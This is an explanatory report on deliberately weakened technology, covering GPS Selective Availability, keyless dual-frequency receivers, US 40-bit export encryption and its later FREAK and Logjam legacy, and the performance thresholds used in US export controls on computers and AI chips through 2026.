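Surveyors needed centimetre accuracy and got it by measuring the radio wave that carries the code. On L1, one cycle of this wave is about 19 centimetres long, and a receiver can measure a small fraction of a cycle. But every cycle looks the same, so the receiver cannot directly measure how many whole cycles lie between it and the satellite. Software has to calculate that number from a series of measurements taken as the satellites move.

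SA affected the carrier as well as both codes, according to the National Academies. Surveyors removed its effect by using two receivers, one at a known point, and subtracting one set of measurements from the other. The subtraction cancelled the dither because both receivers recorded the same clock error.

Surveyors could also do the subtraction later in the office, where they needed no radio link and the speed of the dither didn't matter. A missile needs its position during flight, so in this respect SA hindered weapons more than surveyors, but only if the adversary had no working correction link.

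The Federal Aviation Administration planned to send corrections to aircraft over a whole continent with its Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). A network of ground stations measures the errors, and satellites broadcast the corrections on L1 in a signal like that of GPS, so an aircraft does not need a separate radio for each local station.

The military's dithering and encryption of GPS signals both made WAAS harder to build. As the National Academies describe, WAAS had to send corrections often enough to keep up with the dither, which left less space in its small navigation message for other information, such as warnings about faulty satellites. Encryption prevented civilian aircraft from using the military code on L2 to measure the ionospheric delay, so WAAS needed a large network of ground stations to measure it for them. Each aircraft had to interpolate between the stations' measurements,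 which made its altitude less accurate.

Ending SA would not have made WAAS unnecessary. The National Research Council found that basic GPS would still have fallen short of the aviation agency's requirements for reliability and fault warnings.

### What users could get from the encrypted signal without keys

Encryption worked where degradation failed for military uses of the signal, but this was not true for surveying.

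The Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Signal Specification* (1993) reserved the P code for military use and warned that it would not be available to anyone without valid keys. But surveyors and scientists wanted the second frequency to correct for the ionosphere, and they found ways to use it without knowing the code, including codeless, semi-codeless and cross-correlation techniques (*Inside GNSS*).

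Cross-correlation works because each satellite sends the same secret code on L1 and L2. Normally a receiver compares the incoming signal with its own copy of the code. A keyless receiver has no copy, so it compares the L1 signal with the L2 signal. The shift that makes them match is the difference in their arrival times, and the receiver can use it to calculate the ionospheric delay.

In another method, the receiver multiplies the L2 signal by itself. The code reverses the carrier wave at certain moments, which is equivalent to multiplying it by minus one. Squaring the signal cancels these reversals and leaves a clean carrier to measure, though, like the first method, it does not reveal the code.

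These methods need a much stronger L2 signal than a receiver that knows the code. GPS signals are weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise by the time they reach the ground, and an ordinary receiver can extract them only because it knows the code. The National Research Council found that keyless receivers worked very well in many environments, but measured less precisely than military ones. On vehicles, they were more likely to lose the signal under trees and then took longer to regain their accuracy. The National Academies add that some changes in the ionosphere could make keyless receivers lose count of the carrier's cycles.

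A surveyor with a tripod in an open field could accept these limits, but they were a serious drawback for a fast-moving weapon or for anyone facing jamming. SA also affected the encrypted signal, so the user of a keyless receiver still needed a second receiver or a correction service.

The US government eventually promised to protect this use. *Codeless/Semi-Codeless GPS Access Commitments* records a 2008 notice committing the government to support keyless access until the end of 2020. A 2019 plan extended the commitment until at least two years after 24 satellites broadcast L5, a newer civilian signal. The plan estimated that this would happen in 2027, so the commitment would last until at least 2029, barring a national security requirement.

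The promise did the military little harm, because users without the key could not do what the encryption was meant to prevent. They could not generate the code, so they could not imitate a satellite and deceive a military receiver, and they did not gain the military signal's resistance to jamming. They did gain a correction for the ionosphere, which improved their accuracy.

The main difference between SA and encryption is that anyone at a known location could measure the current error under SA, whereas measuring an encrypted signal does not reveal the key. Without the key, outsiders got only what they could measure, for instance by comparing the signal on its two frequencies or by squaring it.

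### Measurements from May 2000

The United States turned SA off at about 04:05 UTC on 2 May 2000, a few minutes after midnight in Washington. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* covers records from 11 reference stations, including sites in Alaska, Antarctica, Kenya, Siberia and China. The deliberate error disappeared at all of them within a minute or two.

The most careful comparison comes from a station at Erlanger, Kentucky, which recorded its position every 30 seconds for 24 hours on 1 May and again on 3 May. The table compares the results with two forecasts, one from the National Research Council's error budget and one from the government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. All figures are horizontal errors at or near the 95% level.

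| | SA on | SA off | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1995 | 101 m | 32.5 m | 3 times |
| US government forecast | 100 m | 20 m | 5 times |
| Measured at Erlanger | 45.0 m | 6.3 m | 7 times |

The public signal was more accurate than forecast both before and after SA was turned off. With SA on, the error at Erlanger was less than half what the specification allowed, so some users of the lower tier had been losing less accuracy than the official figure implied.

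The figure of 6.3 metres overstates the accuracy of ordinary receivers, however, because the station's receiver used both L1 and L2 to correct for the ionosphere, which a basic civilian model could not do. That correction explains only part of the difference from the Council's forecast. Without the ionospheric error, the Council's budget still gives about 17 metres, so the remaining errors must have been smaller, or the satellites better placed, than the Council had assumed.

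A second measurement, for the Air Force's GPS Support Center, used a simpler civilian receiver, the Trimble SV6. It found a circular error of 2.8 metres in the first few hours. If this figure is a CEP, about 95% of positions were within 6 metres, which is close to the Erlanger result. However, a few hours may not represent a whole day.

Owners of existing receivers got the improvement without changing anything. The official *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* stated that civilian receivers should now, in theory, be as accurate as military ones under normal conditions. It said DGPS users should notice little change because their corrections already removed the error, though operators could send corrections less often and might charge less for them.

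## Weakening a product for foreign buyers: export-grade encryption

The United States could switch off Selective Availability, but it had no such way to remove weakened encryption from software already in use. In the 1990s, US export rules led American companies to build weaker encryption into the products they sold abroad. Those rules ended in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that software still supporting the weak encryption put millions of websites and their visitors at risk.

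Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The export rules limited the length of the key.

### Key length and the cost of a search

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. An extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, because every existing key can now end in either a 0 or a 1. A key of n bits therefore has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher (the method of scrambling) has no hidden flaw, an attacker has to try keys one after another, which is known as a brute-force search. On average the right key turns up halfway through:

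average search time = 2ⁿ⁻¹ / keys tested per second

| Key length | Possible keys | Search compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 65,536 times as long |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 16.8 million times as long |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ times as long |

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. The weaker version therefore saved little computing, and companies made it only because of the export rules.

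### The 40-bit rule and its exceptions

Until late 1996, US law treated most encryption as a munition, and exporters needed the State Department's approval. In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on an easier export route. Mass-market software qualified if it used 40-bit keys with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from the American company RSA Data Security. The law did not limit key length within the United States, where Netscape sold a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys.

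The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study of cryptography policy, lists further conditions. Users had to be unable to alter the encryption, and the public keys that programs used to send each other the 40-bit key could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones because attackers can break them by faster methods than trying every key.

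The council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The lack of a basis was a serious defect because nobody could say what change in computing should cause the government to raise the limit.

Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce how much foreign communication they could read, and wanted export controls to delay this. The licensing process also gave the government detailed knowledge of how American products worked.

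By the mid-1990s, there were several tiers:

| User class | Encryption allowed |
|---|---|
| Buyers in the United States and, in general, Canada | Any strength |
| Banks, in products made only for money transactions | Any strength |
| Banks' other internal messages, and foreign subsidiaries of US firms | Often 56 bits, by individual licence |
| Most other foreign buyers | 40 bits in mass-market software |

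The 56-bit cipher was usually the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in the 1970s for its own unclassified data. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering were also exempt, because they did not conceal data.

The exception for US-controlled firms was an unwritten practice, and sellers often could not find out in advance whether a customer qualified. After more than a year, one company was still waiting for a supposedly routine licence to use its own software with its foreign offices. Intruders copied computer files at another multinational's customer support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the exception did not easily cover the site because a Chinese company owned it.

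The rule also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Netscape limited the downloadable version of its browser to 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too, and most American users chose that version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which domestic customers could replace but often would not. Selling two versions required extra marketing and support, and about half of the American industry's sales were abroad. Many companies therefore made one product, weak enough to export.

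### Lotus Notes: a different strength for each observer

A 40-bit key is equally short for an intelligence agency and a thief. Lotus Notes, a program that companies used to share documents and email, got around this in January 1996 with a key whose strength depended on who was attacking it. Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Notes, announced the scheme at a security conference, as *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996) records. Kaufman (1996), in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, explains how the international edition worked:

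1. The program chose a random 64-bit key to encrypt the data.
2. It encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government and attached the result to the data.
3. The government could recover the 24 bits with its private key and search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which took 16.8 million times as long.

The receiving program could not decrypt the attached field, but it had the full key, so it could encrypt the same 24 bits itself and compare the result with the field. If the field was missing or wrong, the program would not open the document. Anyone who wanted to remove the field therefore had to modify the software at both ends. Kaufman conceded that software alone could not prevent this.

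The program also mixed a secret random number into the field before encrypting it. Without that number, an outsider could have used the public key to encrypt all 16.8 million possible values of the 24 bits and seen which one matched the field, leaving only 40 bits to search. The product would then have been hardly stronger than an ordinary export version.

Customers were much better protected against thieves than with a 40-bit key, but the US government could read their messages with far less effort than anyone else. They also depended on that government to keep a single private key secret. Adam Back, a cryptographer who later found the government's public key inside the program, reported that it was labelled "Big Brother". He also recalled that a government, he thought Sweden's, had adopted Notes for email before it realised what the scheme allowed.

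### How quickly the public broke the keys

In 1995 outsiders began to show publicly how weak the export keys were. The programmer Hal Finney published a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit system and challenged others to read it. From 1997, RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. The table combines the National Research Council's account of two early efforts, the records in Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, and the organisers' figure of 250 days from *Project RC5*.

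| Date | Key | Machines | Time | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | Computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days | About half |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 university workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third |
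| February 1997 | 48-bit | Up to 5,000 computers at once | 13 days | 58% |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days | 52% |
| October 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | Tens of thousands of computers | 250 days | 47% |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | A worldwide network of volunteers | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and the volunteers' network | 22 hours | 22% |

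Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the 3.5-hour search, which revealed the hidden message "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg (1997) reports in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he tested 100 billion keys an hour on idle university machines.

On the day of the announcement, Stewart (1997) predicted the official reply, which was that a 56-bit key would keep the same machines busy for decades. The key has 16 more bits, so:

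3.5 hours × 2¹⁶ = 229,376 hours, or about 26 years

Goldberg had been a little lucky, as Stewart also noticed, because he found the key after trying about 350 billion of the 1.1 trillion possibilities. At his speed, an average search would take 5.5 hours for a 40-bit key and 41 years for a 56-bit key.

Either figure sounds safe, but it assumes that the attacker never buys a new computer. By a common rule of thumb, the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, which cancels one bit of key length each time. The 16 extra bits would therefore last 16 × 1.5 = 24 years, and the protection would shrink steadily until then:

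| Year | Time to find the 56-bit key on the same budget |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 26 years |
| 2003 | 20 months |
| 2009 | 37 days |
| 2015 | 56 hours |
| 2021 | 3.5 hours |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours in July 1998, 17 years ahead of this schedule. The schedule holds the budget and the type of machine constant, and the group changed both. Its machine used chips designed only to test DES keys, and it tested them about 3,200 times as fast as Goldberg's workstations. A key search is also easy to divide among machines, so twice as many machines finish in half the time. Anyone who sets a limit of this kind should calculate how long it will last against the best-funded attacker with specialised equipment, because improvement in ordinary computers gives only the latest date by which it will fail.

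A year before Goldberg's search, Blaze and six other cryptographers and computer scientists had estimated the average search time for attackers with different budgets. The first two rows below give estimates for programmable chips, and the other two for chips designed for key searches.

| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
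| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

If the cheapest equipment in the table ran constantly for three years, each 40-bit key it found would cost 8 cents. The paper recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate protection against the best-funded attackers. For data that had to stay secret for 20 years, it added 14 bits to allow for the expected growth in computing power, for a minimum of about 90 bits.

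The Business Software Alliance, an industry group with an interest in the answer, paid for the meeting behind the paper. Clayton notes that later work found the paper's estimates for programmable chips too optimistic, but correcting them changes the required key length by only a couple of bits. A two-bit correction would raise the cost of breaking a 40-bit key from 8 cents to 32 cents, which is still too cheap for the key to be secure.

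The times in the last row of the table may also explain why an intelligence agency that could break both 40-bit and 56-bit keys would care about the difference. At 0.0002 seconds per 40-bit key, it could find more than 400 million keys a day and read intercepted traffic in bulk, but at 12 seconds per 56-bit key, it could find only 7,200 a day and would have to choose its targets.

### The security agencies' case and industry's case

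The case for the controls was that limiting American products could delay the use of encryption, even though strong ciphers were freely available on the internet. Most people and companies abroad did not encrypt their messages, and few would look for a separate program to do it. They would start only when encryption came built into the software they already used, which was largely American. According to the National Research Council, over half of the world's sales in information technology came from the United States, and a government study had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption.

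The council accepted that the controls had somewhat slowed the spread of encryption. Kaufman, whose employer opposed the controls, similarly conceded in 1996 that no encryption product had come into mass use worldwide and that most communications remained readable.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the controls. Americans could legally use encryption of any strength but seldom did, so foreigners might have neglected it even without the controls. The controls also had little effect on the most important targets, because major powers made their own encryption. The policy probably did more to preserve access to the communications of careless users than to those of dangerous ones, although careless users can include people who interest intelligence agencies.

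Industry complained mainly of lost sales, which proved almost impossible to measure. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, depending on whether they counted only security products or everything that might contain encryption. Officials replied that they approved nearly all applications. Companies told the council that this statistic was misleading because they did not apply when preliminary talks had shown they would be refused.

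The German company Brokat is more persuasive evidence of commercial harm. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a government advisory committee's account of the company. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market. Encryption produced no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the restriction on that one feature had cost American companies sales of whole products.

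Hoffman and colleagues also counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. An industry coalition helped pay for the survey. The number of products is also a poor measure of how well they could replace American ones. The National Research Council looked at brochures from an earlier round of the survey and found a British product that accepted one-character keys. But the council had no reason to think that comparable American products were safer, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be about equal in average quality.

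In the early 1990s, foreign substitutes were scarcer than industry suggested, at least for people who wanted encryption built into everyday software. They became more common as the internet created demand. Legitimate users also needed the stronger encryption they were denied more each year, to protect payments and trade secrets. A policy of delaying access could therefore be defensible in 1992 and much harder to defend by 1999.

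### How the limits ended

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It proposed making products with 56-bit DES easy to export immediately, then raising the threshold periodically as technology improved. Exporters would have to give the government full technical details of their products in confidence. The committee thought the remaining controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt, and that it was better for intelligence if foreigners bought American products with DES than foreign ones with stronger encryption. The plan depended on the rising threshold, since a single machine broke DES two years later.

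The Clinton administration first tried a different bargain. In late 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop a key recovery system within two years. In such a system, a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Business and privacy groups objected to the government helping decide who would hold the keys and who could use them.

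In 1998 the administration dropped this condition for 56-bit products. It also opened the upper tier to more classes of user, including insurers, health organisations and, with some restrictions, online merchants. In September 1999 it announced that it would drop key-length limits for most buyers, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government users everywhere except seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. They could also export retail products to foreign governments.

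After the change, the government no longer asked for weak products, but it could still find out what companies were selling. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes three remaining elements of the export controls: a review before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

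Three lawsuits had meanwhile challenged the controls as a restriction on free speech:

- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal court ruled that the licensing requirement was unconstitutional, and an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion in September to rehear the case, and later sent it back to the panel to consider the new rules.
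- Philip Karn could export a book containing source code but not a diskette with the same code. A court dismissed his constitutional claims, though he was later granted a further hearing.
- Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online. He lost in 1998 and won on appeal in April 2000, after the rules had changed.

No final judgment had struck down the controls by January 2000, so the courts did not end the policy directly. The risk of losing in court may have influenced the administration, but Congress was also pressing for change. A bill to relax the controls had 258 co-sponsors, well over half of the House.

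### Weak modes that outlived the policy

The new rules allowed companies to sell strong encryption, but software already in use still included the weak kind. Web servers had kept support for 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit public keys to communicate with export browsers, and many operators never turned this support off.

In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited these leftovers. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. Virus Bulletin (2015) explains how an attacker positioned between them could interfere:

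1. The browser asks for strong encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the export version.
2. The server, which still supports that version, replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. A flaw in many browsers makes them accept the weak key even though they never asked for it.
4. The attacker breaks the key by factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product it contains, and can then read and alter the traffic.

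In 1999, factoring a 512-bit number took 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer about five months, after two months of preparation, according to Clayton's records. By 2015 it took hours on rented computers. This was still too slow to break a new key for every visitor, but servers usually created one export key and reused it until they restarted. An attacker who broke that key could use it against every vulnerable visitor until the next restart.

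The University of Michigan scanned 14 million websites with certificates that browsers trusted. Between 5.2% and 36.7% of them still supported the export keys, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), while Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* gives a figure of nearly 36%. Of the million most popular domains, 9.6% were vulnerable. The affected sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the National Security Agency, as well as the FBI's public tips page.

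A group that included the Michigan researchers disclosed a related attack, Logjam, in May 2015. It forced connections down to 512-bit keys in Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret key. This time the flaw was in the protocol, so even a browser that followed the standard could be vulnerable. Many servers also used the same prime number, and after about a week of computing on it, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Of the million most popular domains, 8.4% were vulnerable, and fixing this meant changing the settings on each server and updating each browser.

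## Setting a performance limit by country: computers and AI chips

The 40-bit encryption limit was the same for most of the world. For powerful computers, the United States set several limits at once, with higher ones for countries it trusted more. Since 2022 it has used similar limits for the chips that train and run AI models.

To set a performance limit by country, a regulator needs a formula for measuring a machine's performance, a way to group countries, and a threshold for each group. The thresholds also need regular updates because products improve every year.

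### The computer tiers

In the 1990s, US officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from the processor's design, chiefly its clock rate, rather than from timing the computer on a real task. In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, which are described in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

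| Tier | Countries | Licence needed from January 1996 | Licence needed from August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never | Never |
| 2 | Others in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Above 45,000 |
| 3 | About 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 for civilian users, from 2,000 for military ones | Above 28,000 for all users |
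| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others | Sales essentially banned | Sales essentially banned |

Exporters had to work out for themselves whether a sale needed a licence. Under the 1996 rule, as GAO reported, they calculated the computer's MTOPS, checked the customer for links to the military or to weapons programmes, and kept records.

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose five times in six years:

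| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every 15 months on average. But the limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose almost sevenfold in the 17 months after August 2000.

### How officials chose the number

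Officials set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS just above the speed of computers that the industry expected to sell in large numbers, because they thought nobody could control such widely sold products. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a four-processor machine of about 24,000 MTOPS that autumn and an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001.

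This avoids a pointless control, but it is based only on whether substitutes are available, not on what an adversary could do with the machines. A 1998 law required the President to report to Congress on both each time the limit changed, covering foreign availability, all potential military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on US security.

GAO found the reports of 2000 inadequate on all three. The August report covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense Department officials said they lacked the resources for their own review and had taken three of the study's ten categories. Of the 172 uses, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government was releasing.

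On security, the reports asserted that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 could not make good military use of such computers. The study behind this claim had reached no conclusion on the question because the government had not supplied the necessary intelligence. When GAO recommended a panel of experts, the Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying the matter. GAO asked for evidence of these studies and received none.

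In 1998 GAO's auditors noted that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not identified how countries of concern might use the computers, or at what performance levels. In 2002 GAO called for more thorough analysis to justify the increase to 190,000. According to IT World Canada, GAO thought the administration had relied too heavily on evidence from industry associations. The industry probably knew best what it was about to sell, but it also had an interest in high limits.

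### How long a fixed limit lasts

If a product's performance doubles every D months, the time until it reaches a limit is:

months = D × log₂(limit / current performance)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come. The table applies the formula to the 28,000 MTOPS limit, counting from the date each product goes on sale and taking 3,500 MTOPS as the speed of a fast single processor.

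| Product | MTOPS | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 3,500 | 36 months | 54 months |
| Four-processor computer | 24,000 | 2.7 months | 4 months |
| Eight-processor computer | 26,000 | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |

The doubling time matters less here than the choice of product. A limit that seems likely to last three years or more when compared with a single processor lasts only weeks when compared with an eight-processor computer. Tripling the limit also does not triple how long it lasts. The increase from 28,000 to 85,000 added 1.6 doublings, or between 19 and 29 months. The government raised the limit again after 12 months.

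A regulator can use the same formula to set a review date. The regulator should apply it to the fastest product that sellers will soon ship in bulk.

### Clusters and the new measure of 2006

Buyers could connect several computers to exceed the performance limit, so updating the limit would not have made the controls effective. Three of the 24,000 MTOPS computers, each exportable to China without a licence, add up to 72,000 MTOPS. By May 1999, when the civilian limit for tier 3 was still 7,000 MTOPS, engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, according to GAO.

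Adding up the MTOPS of a cluster's machines overstates its performance, because the machines lose time waiting for each other's data. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, also said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. But the officials said that countries such as China and India had the expertise to build clusters, and one Indian facility on a US blacklist was advertising its own design. A limit low enough to prevent countries from building clusters would have had to cover ordinary office computers.

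MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It did not account for how fast a processor could fetch data from memory. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that computers' delivered performance varied by a factor of two from their ratings.

In 2006 the government replaced its earlier measure of computer performance with weighted teraflops. The new formula counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second, then multiplies by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors are specialised chips that work on long rows of numbers at once. A computer whose ordinary processors perform 2.5 trillion calculations a second scores 0.75, which became the limit for tier 3. The weights made the rule three times as strict for specialised processors, which were harder to replace with a cluster, but did nothing to stop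 clustering itself. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the accompanying report still did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 law.

### Calculating whether an AI chip is over the limit

When the Commerce Department restricted AI chips in October 2022, it needed a formula suited to them. AI chips can trade precision for speed. A typical one performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers in the same time, so a simple count of operations would depend on which kind the maker chose to report. Total processing performance (TPP) solves this by multiplying the two:

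TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives 4,992 in both cases, slightly above the limit of 4,800. If a chip's results differ, the highest counts.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Companies train large models on thousands of connected chips, so a slow connection should make a cluster less useful. This second condition was meant to address the problem that had made the computer controls ineffective.

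### Chips made for China

Nvidia responded with chips that met only one of the two conditions. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and the newer H100 with slower connections. The table shows these and two later chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
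| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | About 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The slower connection turned out to be a small handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

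By then the United States had closed this route. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule. As Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, it dropped the connection speed and added a limit on performance density, to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them. A chip now needed a full licence if it had either:

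- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Exporters of chips in a band below this had to notify the government and wait for approval. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

The change extended the rule to at least one consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The card has a TPP of about 5,300, and only the condition on connection speed had kept it outside the rule. Nvidia made a slower version for China.

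Nvidia made the H20 for data centres. With a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, the chip was just under both thresholds of the lower band, so Nvidia could sell it freely. It had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, which the rule did not count. A chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good for running them.

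The government responded in April 2025 with a letter telling Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20 and chips with similar memory or connection speeds. That summer the government changed course and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

Nvidia had around a year to sell each version before the regulator restricted it. Any published formula encourages this, because a manufacturer can design a chip to stay within the limit and will keep whatever capabilities the formula doesn't measure. The regulator can shorten the delay by writing to one company, as it did over the H20, but other companies then can't tell from the published rules what is allowed.

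### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the chip controls to nearly the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, describes them:

- Tier 1 consisted of 18 countries, which faced the fewest restrictions.
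- Tier 2 was most of the world. A company there could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, equal to 1,700 H100s. Larger purchases needed a licence or a special status for the data centre.
- Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, which faced full restrictions.

The rule limited each buyer's total computing power, so it dealt with clusters better than a limit per chip could. But the limit applied to each company separately, and Burga points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars, while 1,700 H100s were worth $42.5 million. He proposed cutting the allowance to 200 chips in countries with a high risk of smuggling, unless the chips had security features. One such feature estimates a chip's location by timing how long it takes to respond to a signal from a nearby server.

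Sorting countries into tiers caused more trouble than calculating the performance limits. Poland, a NATO member that had previously faced no restrictions on AI chips, was placed in tier 2. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and US allies, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it took another 18 months to remove the rule formally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, since some parts restated older guidance.

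### What China may buy in December 2026

President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Together with the November 2026 rule on rented chips, it produces the following position:

| What a Chinese company wants | US policy |
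|---|---|
| Controlled chips in China with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Faster chips in China | Presumption of denial, meaning that the government expects to refuse |
| Controlled chips for its own data centre in another country | Presumption of denial |
| Rented use of more than 12 million TPP in someone else's data centre abroad | The supplier of the chips needs a licence |

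The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. The new limit is just above the TPP of another existing product, AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. Officials had set the August 2000 computer limit in much the same way.

This time, however, regulators tried to stop companies from designing chips to fall just within the performance limit. The easier review covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

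The rule also caps exports of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and those exports may not delay American orders. Such a cap is easier to keep up to date than a performance limit because it adjusts automatically as US shipments change.

The review applies only to exports from the United States. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to enter the United States first. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government collects a 25% tariff on them when they arrive.

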